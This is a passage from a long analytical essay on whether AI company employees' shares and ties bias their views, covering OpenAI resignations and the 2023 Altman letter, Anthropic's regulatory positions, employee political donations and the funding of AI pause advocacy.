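One OpenAI safety researcher who resigned in February 2024 answered "no comment" when asked why. He may have been bound by an agreement, or he may have wanted privacy. Another former employee said publicly that he was under no such obligation, which makes his statements easier to interpret. When OpenAI announced that it was releasing people from these agreements, it wasn't immediately clear that everyone had been told, and anyone still bound could not safely say so.

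More former employees have since criticized OpenAI. Kokotajlo and others accused the company of recklessly racing to build AGI and using hardball tactics to keep workers quiet, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees, according to Fortune (2025).

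Markov was working at Anthropic by then. His accusation may be entirely true, but it was convenient for his new employer. People who leave one AI company for another still have a conflict of interest, and those who leave the industry often keep their shares.

### The letter that brought Altman back

The employee letter with the most signatures supported a chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within days. The crisis had put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

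Critics can reasonably note that the staff had a lot of money at stake and overwhelmingly took the side that protected it. The financial reward was also much closer and more certain than usual, because threatening to resign en masse could plausibly save the sale.

But employees had other good reasons to sign. The board had explained very little, so they had almost nothing to weigh against their own experience of Altman. Many had joined recently and probably had few vested shares to sell, although they still stood to gain from the company's survival. Once most of their colleagues had signed, refusing would have been conspicuous. Even Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, signed.

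More than nine in ten employees signed the letter, so an outsider can't learn much by comparing signers with non-signers. The letter is also evidence of what employees were willing to do rather than what they believed. An employee could have knowingly signed for the money, which would be self-interest but not motivated reasoning. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI's staff would unite to protect the company than that money had biased their views about AI safety.

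### OpenAI's economists

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a Wired report. At least one other team member had left. Wired's sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish negative findings, such as estimates of how many jobs AI might replace.

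The team had moved within the company the year before. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI broke up the group he led and put its economists under a new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, Fortune (2024) reports. Chatterji reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team later published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Brundage had made a similar complaint, saying that so many people reviewed OpenAI's work, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about.

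OpenAI replied that it had broadened the team's scope. Kwon told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it was releasing AI into the world, it should also help solve the problems AI caused. A company can reasonably ask this of its economists, but the request could also be a polite way to discourage bad news. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the studies OpenAI decided not to publish.

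If Cunningham is right, the dispute is good evidence that a company's interests can shape what its researchers publish. It is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because managers can hold back an unwelcome result without anyone changing their mind about it. The resignations could have a longer-lasting effect, since a team that loses its most frustrated members will need less pressure to produce results the company likes.

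### What employees say in private

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, asking what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades. Sun told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected AI to replace large numbers of workers within a few years and thought young people would suffer most.

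Researchers who tell a journalist that their work will put many people out of a job have not convinced themselves that it is harmless. If OpenAI's economists privately agree with the people Sun interviewed, the company's optimistic publications about productivity leave out the job losses they expect, which would again be self-censorship or company control over publication.

Sun heard several reasons for continuing anyway. Some researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Some wanted to secure their own future because they feared that AI would leave people without wealth in a "permanent underclass". A few didn't much mind if machines ended up in charge. Researchers who admit that they want to avoid poverty are being honest about a selfish motive, so they have less need of a flattering excuse.

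Others told Sun that advanced AI was coming whatever they did. This reason looks the most like motivated reasoning, since someone who believes it never has to ask whether she should quit. Coxon urged researchers not to dismiss the question by telling themselves that it was happening anyway. The belief could still be partly true, because one engineer's resignation rarely delays a model by much, but thousands of people acting together might have an effect.

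Sun's interviews have an advantage over the public letters because her subjects had less reason to worry about their employers. But she chose them informally, and they included friends and acquaintances as well as strangers. She gave no figures for how many held each view. Researchers may also want to impress a journalist they know, even off the record.

### Forecasts

Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave a higher estimate than Hubinger's "more than 10%". He put the risk of human extinction at 70% unless governments regulate more strictly or the companies slow down together, according to Free Press Journal. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

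These numbers are a poor test of whether working for an AI company makes people underestimate the danger, though they don't suggest that it does. Hubinger and Williams volunteered their estimates during a public argument. The survey was three years older, asked about a longer period and included researchers from industry as well as universities. A proper comparison would ask both groups the same question at the same time and count the people who declined to answer.

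Even then, it would be hard to say which answer suits an AI company, because a low estimate makes the work seem more acceptable, while a high one makes the technology sound powerful and the company's safety team sound essential. Selection could also make the groups differ before anyone received a share.

It would be better to ask employees for two estimates of the risk of catastrophe, one if their company stays at the frontier and one if it stops. Suppose an Anthropic employee puts the risk at 20% if Anthropic stays and 25% if it stops, while a critic says 25% if it stays and 20% if it stops. If both expect it to stay, a normal survey would record 20% and 25%, and they would seem to mostly agree even though they hold opposite views on whether Anthropic should stay at the frontier. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters, could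 ask a pair of questions like this.

### Who the public never hears from

Employees who resign publicly or sign letters are not a random sample of staff. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If he was right, a survey of the remaining staff would have missed many of the people most likely to criticize the company.

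News coverage, by contrast, overrepresents departures over safety. CNN (2026) described a wave of departures in February 2026, including that of the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who warned that "the world is in peril". Suppose 200 people leave a company in a year. Ten leave over safety and say so publicly, while the other 190 leave for unrelated reasons and get no coverage. Every departure in the news would then be about safety, although safety caused only 5% of all departures.

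Money also affects who can afford to speak out. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had been at their companies for years and presumably had vested stock. A recent graduate with debts, or an immigrant whose visa depends on the job, might share their views but be unable to leave. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are also unusual in that the organizers, as thezvi points out, seem to have focused on well-known and senior people. Senior people usually own more shares, but they are also harder to punish for signing.

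## Does insiders' support for AI regulation serve their companies?

Two groups of critics doubt that employees who ask governments to regulate their own industry are putting safety ahead of their shares. One group says the rules would protect the leading AI companies from competition, and the other says insiders support only rules that would barely affect their companies. If either is right, an employee's support for regulation is poor evidence that she thinks independently of her employer.

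### Rules as protection from rivals

The first charge is regulatory capture, in which rules or oversight come to serve the interests of those being overseen. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. As Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Sacks's theory is that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic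 can easily meet.

Regulation could give Anthropic an advantage over smaller rivals even if everyone at the company is sincere. Suppose a testing rule costs every large developer $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so the rule would cost it 0.08% of revenue, compared with 5% for a challenger with revenue of $1 billion. Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, makes this argument in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, calling regulation "less a brake than a moat" for such a rich company.

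Dario Amodei has replied several times. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he pointed out that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. In August 2026 he told Sacks and others that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or cheap models.

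An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would protect nearly every startup, but not a competitor with $1 billion in revenue, which is far more likely than a startup to take Anthropic's customers. Amodei's reply is therefore a better answer to the complaint about startups than to the one about competition.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, with exemptions for less capable models from startups and universities. The same test could be harder for an open model to pass, because its maker can't monitor users or withdraw the model after release. That might be a sound safety reason to test open models strictly, but strict testing would also suit a company that sells access to closed models.

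### Rules that companies can live with

People who want a halt to AI development think the rules Anthropic supports are far too weak. In their view, a company that needs investors to pay for its computing power can't back a law that might make the investment worthless. Its policy staff soon learn which proposals not to raise, and may stop thinking about them without being told to.

Anthropic's proposals from 2025 fit this theory well. In June of that year, Amodei called for a national standard requiring developers of powerful models to publish how they test for dangers and reduce them. He said Anthropic already released this information and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Amodei wanted disclosure to be compulsory because companies might become more secretive as their models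 grew more powerful, which is a sensible reason. But a law requiring what the three leading companies already do would cost them very little.

In July, Anthropic (2026) went further, writing that transparency alone was insufficient and that governments should be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Pause advocates can answer that no such law exists, so supporting one has not yet hurt the company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who wants much stricter action, calls even what Anthropic regards as the best practice "woefully inadequate".

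Both charges can be true of the same rule. The $50 million testing requirement would burden a challenger much more than Anthropic, and Anthropic could still build whatever it liked. But the charges lead to different predictions about what the company will ask for. If it wants protection from rivals, it should welcome powerful regulators, advance approval and rules that cover smaller companies. If it wants to be left alone, it should resist at least powerful regulators and advance approval.

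### What Anthropic asked for in the states

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a proposed new state agency and to punish companies mainly after they caused harm, instead of policing their precautions beforehand. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support only after legislators made several of the changes it requested.

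The bill would have subjected Anthropic to outside audits, and to lawsuits if its carelessness led to disaster. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and few smaller rivals were spending that much, so most would have had no direct costs. Some feared the bill would hurt them indirectly by leading large companies to stop releasing the open models on which startups build.

Anthropic's requests made the bill milder, which supports the pause advocates' view but fits poorly with Sacks's theory. A company that wanted to crush its rivals would have liked a new agency and advance checks, because a rich company can handle them most easily.

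Anthropic supported SB 53, the narrower California law that followed in 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes at its August 2026 rate. Amodei says that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. The law therefore costs startups almost nothing and Anthropic not much more, so it is probably the best example of a rule that a company can accept.

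New York's RAISE Act, written mainly by state assemblyman Alex Bores, is a similar transparency law. When the legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, Clark complained that it was too broad and that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. New York later narrowed it to resemble California's law, so its costs are much the same as those of SB 53, and Anthropic welcomed the result. Clark's complaint served Anthropic's interests as well as those of its small rivals, so it is weak evidence about his motives, though a company seeking to burden those rivals would have had no reason to make it.

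### Pre-emption of state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei opposed the ban because it offered no national rules in exchange, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. It would have spared Anthropic the cost of complying with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also have helped smaller companies, which can't easily afford the lawyers needed to comply with many states' rules.

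At the time, Amodei still preferred a single federal standard to differing state laws, as most large companies would. By November 2026 he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed any exemption from civil liability, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic could then face stricter rules in some states and lawsuits in all of them. Smaller rivals would face the same unless each state exempted them.

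A company trying to capture its regulator, or just to avoid trouble, would more likely ask for one lenient national law and protection from lawsuits, so neither motive explains Anthropic's position well. But the position is easy for Anthropic to hold until a state passes a law that hurts the company.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed three steps, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes:

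- every leading developer would admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees;
- developers in democratic countries would receive a waiver from antitrust law, so that they could agree on limits to the rate of progress;
- the United States would seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly ending in a full pause.

Anthropic was about to go public, and the essay could have led its underwriters to cut the price or postpone the IPO, according to the Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. The IPO ten weeks later was the largest ever, but Amodei could not have been sure of that in September. Some readers instead called the essay a marketing ploy for the IPO, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

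The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in August. The same contract would cost a smaller rival with $1 billion in annual revenue a fifth of that revenue, though a smaller company would presumably need less evaluation.

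The antitrust waiver deserves the most suspicion. If the leading developers slow down together, each saves money on computing and none loses its place. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, so they evidently did not think it would help Anthropic at their expense. But all four companies would gain from keeping newcomers out. However, a limit that applied only to the most capable models would give everyone behind them time to catch up. It would hurt newcomers only once they reached the limit themselves and could not overtake the leaders.

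In a second, more detailed essay on 30 November, Amodei called for a law that would let regulators block dangerous training runs as well as releases. He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build a more capable successor, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. These rules would apply only to frontier companies. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day version of the wait.

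The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) argues that this sacrifice was small and impossible to verify. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and its products kept appearing on time. A month earlier, its prospectus had mentioned a similar delay as a risk to investors. The shares rose 7% to 9% on the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not have caused the rise. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

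An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. If he is right, Anthropic has sometimes accepted a competitive loss without any law requiring it.

The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits two explanations. A company might do a little itself and ask the law to require more of everyone because it believes slowing down alone would be too damaging, or because it wants to look responsible while giving up little. Amodei did not say how capable a model would have to be before regulators could block it, and he still rejects a halt by democratic countries alone. If Anthropic supports a specific threshold that would stop one of its own models, it will be hard to argue that the company backs only rules it can easily tolerate.

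### The companies' political money

Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Public First Action promotes AI safeguards and also funds super PACs, which are political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic restricted both gifts to public education and policy work and barred the group from using them to influence any election. Many people expected the first gift to pay for campaign ads until an Anthropic spokesperson explained the restriction to Transformer for its article *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

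Restricting a donation to education matters less than it seems, because the donation frees other money for elections. Scripps News reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic has also spent on elections itself, giving $900,000 to California Democratic committees and turnout efforts days before the vote, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026).

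The main opposing group is Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife personally gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also back it. OpenAI says it is staying out. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
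|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores lost his June primary for a New York House seat by 39% to 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reports that Wiener won his race and that his opponent conceded the day after the election.

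Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" had spent millions to get Bores elected (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Public First Action does not name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to super PACs came from anonymous donors other than Anthropic. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million more to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

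The anonymous donors might be Anthropic's founders or employees, or they might have no connection to the industry. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC, though it also funds a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. Hiding its own funders makes a campaign for transparency in AI look worse, and it makes it impossible to say how much of the money for regulation comes from people with shares in AI developers.

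### Do employees donate as their bosses do?

Employees' own donations are easier to trace because US candidates must report the employer of anyone who gives them more than $200. Mission Local added up the donations in federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026.

| Recipient | Anthropic employees | OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
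| Wiener's campaign | About $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
| Dream NYC, a pro-Bores super PAC | $790,000 from one person | $200,000 from one person |
| Public First's main super PAC | $2.2 million from five people | No total given |
| Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC | No total given | $205,000 from two people |

Anthropic's employees gave about $3.4 million in these categories, and six people gave 87% of it. The 45 who donated to Bores are less than 1% of the staff. These donations are therefore evidence about a small, wealthy group with strong opinions, and they are hardly any evidence about the rest of the staff.

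Employees often donate to the political candidates their chief executive supports. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2020) found that candidates whom a chief executive supported received about three times as much money from employees as other candidates did. The link held around changes of chief executive, including those caused by retirement or death, so it probably doesn't arise only because people choose like-minded employers. *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz, 2022) found that 16.7% of employees' donations at 12,737 US companies went to candidates whom the employer's political committee also supported.

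Anthropic looks like an example of this, because Amodei gave Public First $1 million in May 2026 and his employees supported the same side. But Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that the employees had already given Bores $186,000 by the end of March. That was nearly three-quarters of their total by June. They could still have been following the company's well-known position on regulation.

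If OpenAI employees simply copied their leaders, they should have leaned toward Brockman's side, yet the largest donors among them supported Bores. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees were "not blindly following" their employers. The test is imperfect because Brockman is the president, while chief executive Sam Altman gave only $7,000, to a senator who favors regulation. Still, employees at two competing companies gave to the same candidates although their leaders disagreed, which suggests that shared beliefs about AI matter more here than obedience. Transformer attributes some of the giving to effective altruism, which has followers at both companies.

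Financial self-interest doesn't explain the donations well either. In April 2026 Bores proposed taxing AI use and equity in frontier AI companies to support displaced workers. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares could lose far more from that tax than she could gain from new burdens on Anthropic's competitors. Still, Bores and Wiener are best known for transparency laws that Anthropic accepts. An employee who has talked herself into believing that her company should stay at the frontier could support both men without questioning that belief.

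In April 2026, Anthropic also announced a company political committee, AnthroPAC, funded by voluntary donations from its employees. Transformer reports that employees have given it $119,019. Donors let the company choose the candidates, so their donations are better evidence of trust in Anthropic than of independent political views.

OpenAI's employees may have influenced Brockman, the company's president, more than he influenced them. After Bores lost, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from staff. The employees who objected were opposing a powerful executive and trying to stop funding for a campaign that would have spared their company stricter rules. Some may have worried mainly about OpenAI's reputation, but they had little to gain financially by objecting.

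## Will donors who grew rich from AI companies fund those companies' critics?

Anthropic's employees have mostly given their political money to candidates who want rules the company can accept. They have promised far larger sums to charity, and critics expect a similar pattern there, with the money paying for research and safety tests and very little reaching people who want the companies to stop.

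In *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), jenn reminded effective altruists that easy money in 2022 had attracted applicants who only pretended to care about the movement's causes. One reader replied that the new donors' conflicts of interest were a bigger worry, and wrote that "most people are very hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them." The reader was talking about charities that hope for donations, though Transformer quoted the line as a prediction about donors. The actual prediction about donors was milder. People who still work at an AI developer, or have much of their wealth in AI shares, would disproportionately fund charities that fit their "personal interests and viewpoints".

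Almost everyone gives to charities whose viewpoints they share, so these donors could decline to fund the companies' critics without being biased. To show motivated reasoning, one would need evidence that the donors' interests shaped their viewpoints. The best evidence would be that similar people with no stake in an AI company give differently.

### How donors could converge without an order

A March 2026 essay on an effective altruism forum describes how donors' shared ties might influence what they fund. Some effective altruists took jobs at AI companies because they considered AI safety a priority. The companies became enormously valuable, and the employees are now donating to the movement's nonprofits, including some that evaluate their employers. Without accusing anyone of hypocrisy, the essay suggests that because these donors share friends, news sources, advisers and a financial interest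 in Anthropic, they may favor the same kinds of work even if nobody tells them to.

The essayist expects these donors to favor safety tests that feed into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, alignment research that also improves the company's products, and policy work that makes its approach look legitimate. The essayist expects them to give little to groups that want Anthropic to slow down, stop or submit to outside authority, such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and possibly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute.

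According to Transformer, Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit could meet that requirement by owning no shares and still depend on people who own many shares for its budget.

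Advisers could make the donors' choices even more alike. Someone who helps Anthropic staff give to animal charities says most prefer to donate through funds because they lack the time or expertise to choose charities themselves. A few asked what percentage they should give to each cause. The adviser admits that this account serves their professional interests, but it is plausible for people who work long hours.

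Suppose 1,000 donors have $100,000 each, and 50 of them think pause advocacy is the best use of it. If everyone gives directly, pause groups receive $5 million. Now suppose 800 of the donors, including 40 of those 50, hand their money to a fund that doesn't fund pause groups. Pause groups then receive $1 million, although nobody has changed their mind.

The reader who commented on jenn's post described another way advisers could affect the outcome. Suppose an adviser has two clients, an Anthropic employee and a retired banker. The banker was going to give $1 million to a group that tests AI models, but the employee funds that group instead, so the banker gives her $1 million to a pause group. The employee's gift has in effect funded the pause group. An adviser who thinks the employee would mind might stop recommending pause groups to the banker too.

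Donors have very few advisers to choose from. An April 2026 forum post about Anthropic's expected IPO relayed an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025, a year in which it gave out more than $140 million. An Anthropic employee replied to the post that the IPO wasn't certain and warned against career changes that would be hard to reverse if the money never came. Anthropic went public in November, but the pledges could still lose value if its share price falls.

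The donation match may also steer money away from campaigns, whatever the donors believe. One employee's account of the match mentions only 501(c)(3) charities, whose lobbying US law limits. If the match excludes lobbying groups, an early employee's $1 million of shares becomes $4 million for a research charity but at most $1 million for a lobbying group. She would prefer the lobbying group only if she thought it more than four times as effective per dollar. Donations to candidates also aren't tax-deductible, according to a reader's correction to an article in Transformer.

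### Reasons to reject pause advocacy on its merits

Donors may decline to fund pause groups because they think a pause campaign will fail. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has argued about this with effective altruists online. Some of them disagreed with her because they weren't sure how the public would react to a pause movement, how much useful safety work people can do inside the companies, or how likely a catastrophe is. One asked what her advocacy had achieved and what it had cost.

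Elmore replied that effective altruists demand rigor so that they don't have to consider whether she is right. She complained that they stayed away from her protests and then dismissed the protests for their small turnout. She also argued that they are wrong to treat a pause campaign as a failure unless it wins a full international pause, because it could still make weaker safety rules more acceptable. This last argument seems strong, but a donor with no AI shares could still reject it, for example out of fear that a protest movement would make lawmakers less willing to listen to safety experts.

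People who fear that the new money will be wasted also make assumptions about the technology. One commenter on the flotation post expected the money to pay for "armies" of technical researchers who would reassure the public while the companies raced ahead. The commenter suspects that nobody can make superintelligence safe, in which case this would be terrible. But if researchers can solve the problem, paying more of them is an obvious step. The post's author thought alignment research was worth pursuing but agreed that political advocacy was neglected, and later urged individual donors to switch from funding research to funding lobbying groups.

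A reader of the March essay pointed out that selection could also explain a lot of the giving, and the essayist agreed. Someone who joined Anthropic because she thought technical work could make AI safe will naturally want to fund technical work.

Simple greed is a poor explanation. A donor who cared only about her shares might fund groups that fight regulation, but Transformer expects industry-friendly groups such as the Abundance Institute to get little of the Anthropic money either. Donors could still have a subtler bias toward rules that suit Anthropic in particular.

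Anthropic's staff also disagree with one another, and pause groups are small enough for a few dissenters to make a big difference. Elmore's group, PauseAI US, has three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000. About 2,650 Anthropic employees take part in the donation match. If one in 500 of them gave PauseAI US $1 million, it would receive about $5 million, more than eleven times its budget. But if all the others gave $1 million each to groups that Anthropic is comfortable with, those groups would receive more than $2.6 billion. Critics could therefore be right about the overall balance of funding even if PauseAI US became much richer.

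### Holly Elmore's accusation

Elmore organized effective altruists at Harvard and worked for a research group in the movement before she began advocating a pause in AI development. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause. She now believes it refused "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

She experienced the refusal firsthand but inferred the motive. When she made the accusation, she didn't say what Open Philanthropy's reasons were, so readers can't judge whether they were nonsensical. She also offered no document or witness to show that anyone there was thinking about Anthropic.

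Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest. Moskovitz, its main funder, still personally owned a stake in Anthropic in 2023, and Karnofsky, one of its founders, was married to an Anthropic co-founder. One critic of Open Philanthropy argued that its leaders' friendships with Anthropic's leaders were probably a worse conflict than money.

The funder's stated constraints suggest a different motive. According to the flotation post, Coefficient Giving says publicly that it is badly placed to fund politically charged advocacy. Much of its money comes through Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's private foundation, which can't fund political campaigns and faces tight restrictions on lobbying. By early 2025, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, work on whether digital minds could be sentient, and organizations linked to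 the rationalist community, including MIRI. People who debated these cuts online attributed many of them to reputational risk.

Anthropic had no obvious reason to care about most of those cuts, so a general wish to avoid controversy explains them better than loyalty to the company. MIRI is an exception, because it also wants AI development to stop. But these decisions don't show why Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down in 2023. The legal limits don't fully explain it either, since a foundation can legally pay for public education about the case for a pause.

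A funder that wanted to protect Anthropic and one that only wanted to avoid controversy would both be likely to reject a group like Elmore's. Suppose the first would do so 95% of the time and the second 80%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a rejection should barely change anyone's opinion of the funder's motive. As one participant in the discussion pointed out, a funder that rejects a group may strongly oppose it or may think it narrowly missed the standard for a grant.

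Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient Giving should have become more open to funding pause advocacy afterwards if the stake was what had stopped it. This is only a partial test, because Coefficient Giving now invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Anthropic's employees are among the most promising prospects. It still has a reason to stay on good terms with them, so a continued refusal would not show whether the stake had been the obstacle.

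Coefficient Giving has also encouraged others to fund what it won't. Transformer reports that in October 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged holding too large a share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. A funder that wanted to keep money from Anthropic's critics would have little reason to invite other donors, though this doesn't show that Coefficient Giving ever recommended Elmore's group.

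Ordinary effective altruists may like PauseAI more than the large funders do. When users of a forum voted in 2024 on how to divide a donation fund, PauseAI ranked high but narrowly missed getting any of the money. Most of the voters presumably had no shares in an AI company, so this difference in support is what critics would expect if money or connections bias the large funders. But forum users could vote without giving any money, and they didn't have to defend a grant to a foundation's lawyers.

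### An Anthropic investor who funds restrictions

Elmore denies that her group struggles to raise money, and names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most or all of the money for its main grant rounds from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and was one of Anthropic's first investors. He is an industry-linked donor, meaning some of his money comes from pay, equity or investment in an AI developer.

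Tallinn put $19.01 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that the next year's round came to $34.92 million. The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the 89 organizations the fund recommended.

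Critics have asked Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He calls the criticism fair, but answers that leading AI founders can easily raise money without him, that he can give away more if his investments do well, and that the world will need his donations most if AI advances quickly. This is a convenient argument for someone who owns Anthropic shares, although he also says that his money is hard to get out of startups and may arrive too late if AI develops fast. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he didn't want to become biased in its favor.

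Tallinn's published funding priorities have included liability laws, certification of data centers, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. An investor protecting his holdings would not choose these priorities. One critic told him that the proposals were too complicated to restrain the companies and that he should support people already fighting new data centers. Tallinn thanked the critic, agreed that his list was out of date and passed the comments to the people revising it.

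He also takes advice from people who strongly disagree with Anthropic. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the twelve people who evaluated grants, including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter action than Anthropic does.

However, PauseAI US titled an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund "SFF main round did us dirty!", which suggests that it got less than it hoped for, or nothing, from the fund's largest pool in at least one year. If evaluators who want AI development to stop can be unimpressed by a particular pause group, other funders may be too, for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

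Tallinn's giving shows that owning a stake in an AI company doesn't prevent a donor from supporting restrictions on it. It is weaker evidence about employees, because he made money before Anthropic existed, has no boss there, and didn't spend years among colleagues who believe in the company. If bias comes mainly from working for somebody, as the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest, an investor like Tallinn should be less biased than an employee with the same number of shares.

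### What AI company staff have funded so far

The public record of gifts by Anthropic's staff is mostly about politics, because US candidates and super PACs must name their larger donors.

| Recipient | Known gifts from Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|
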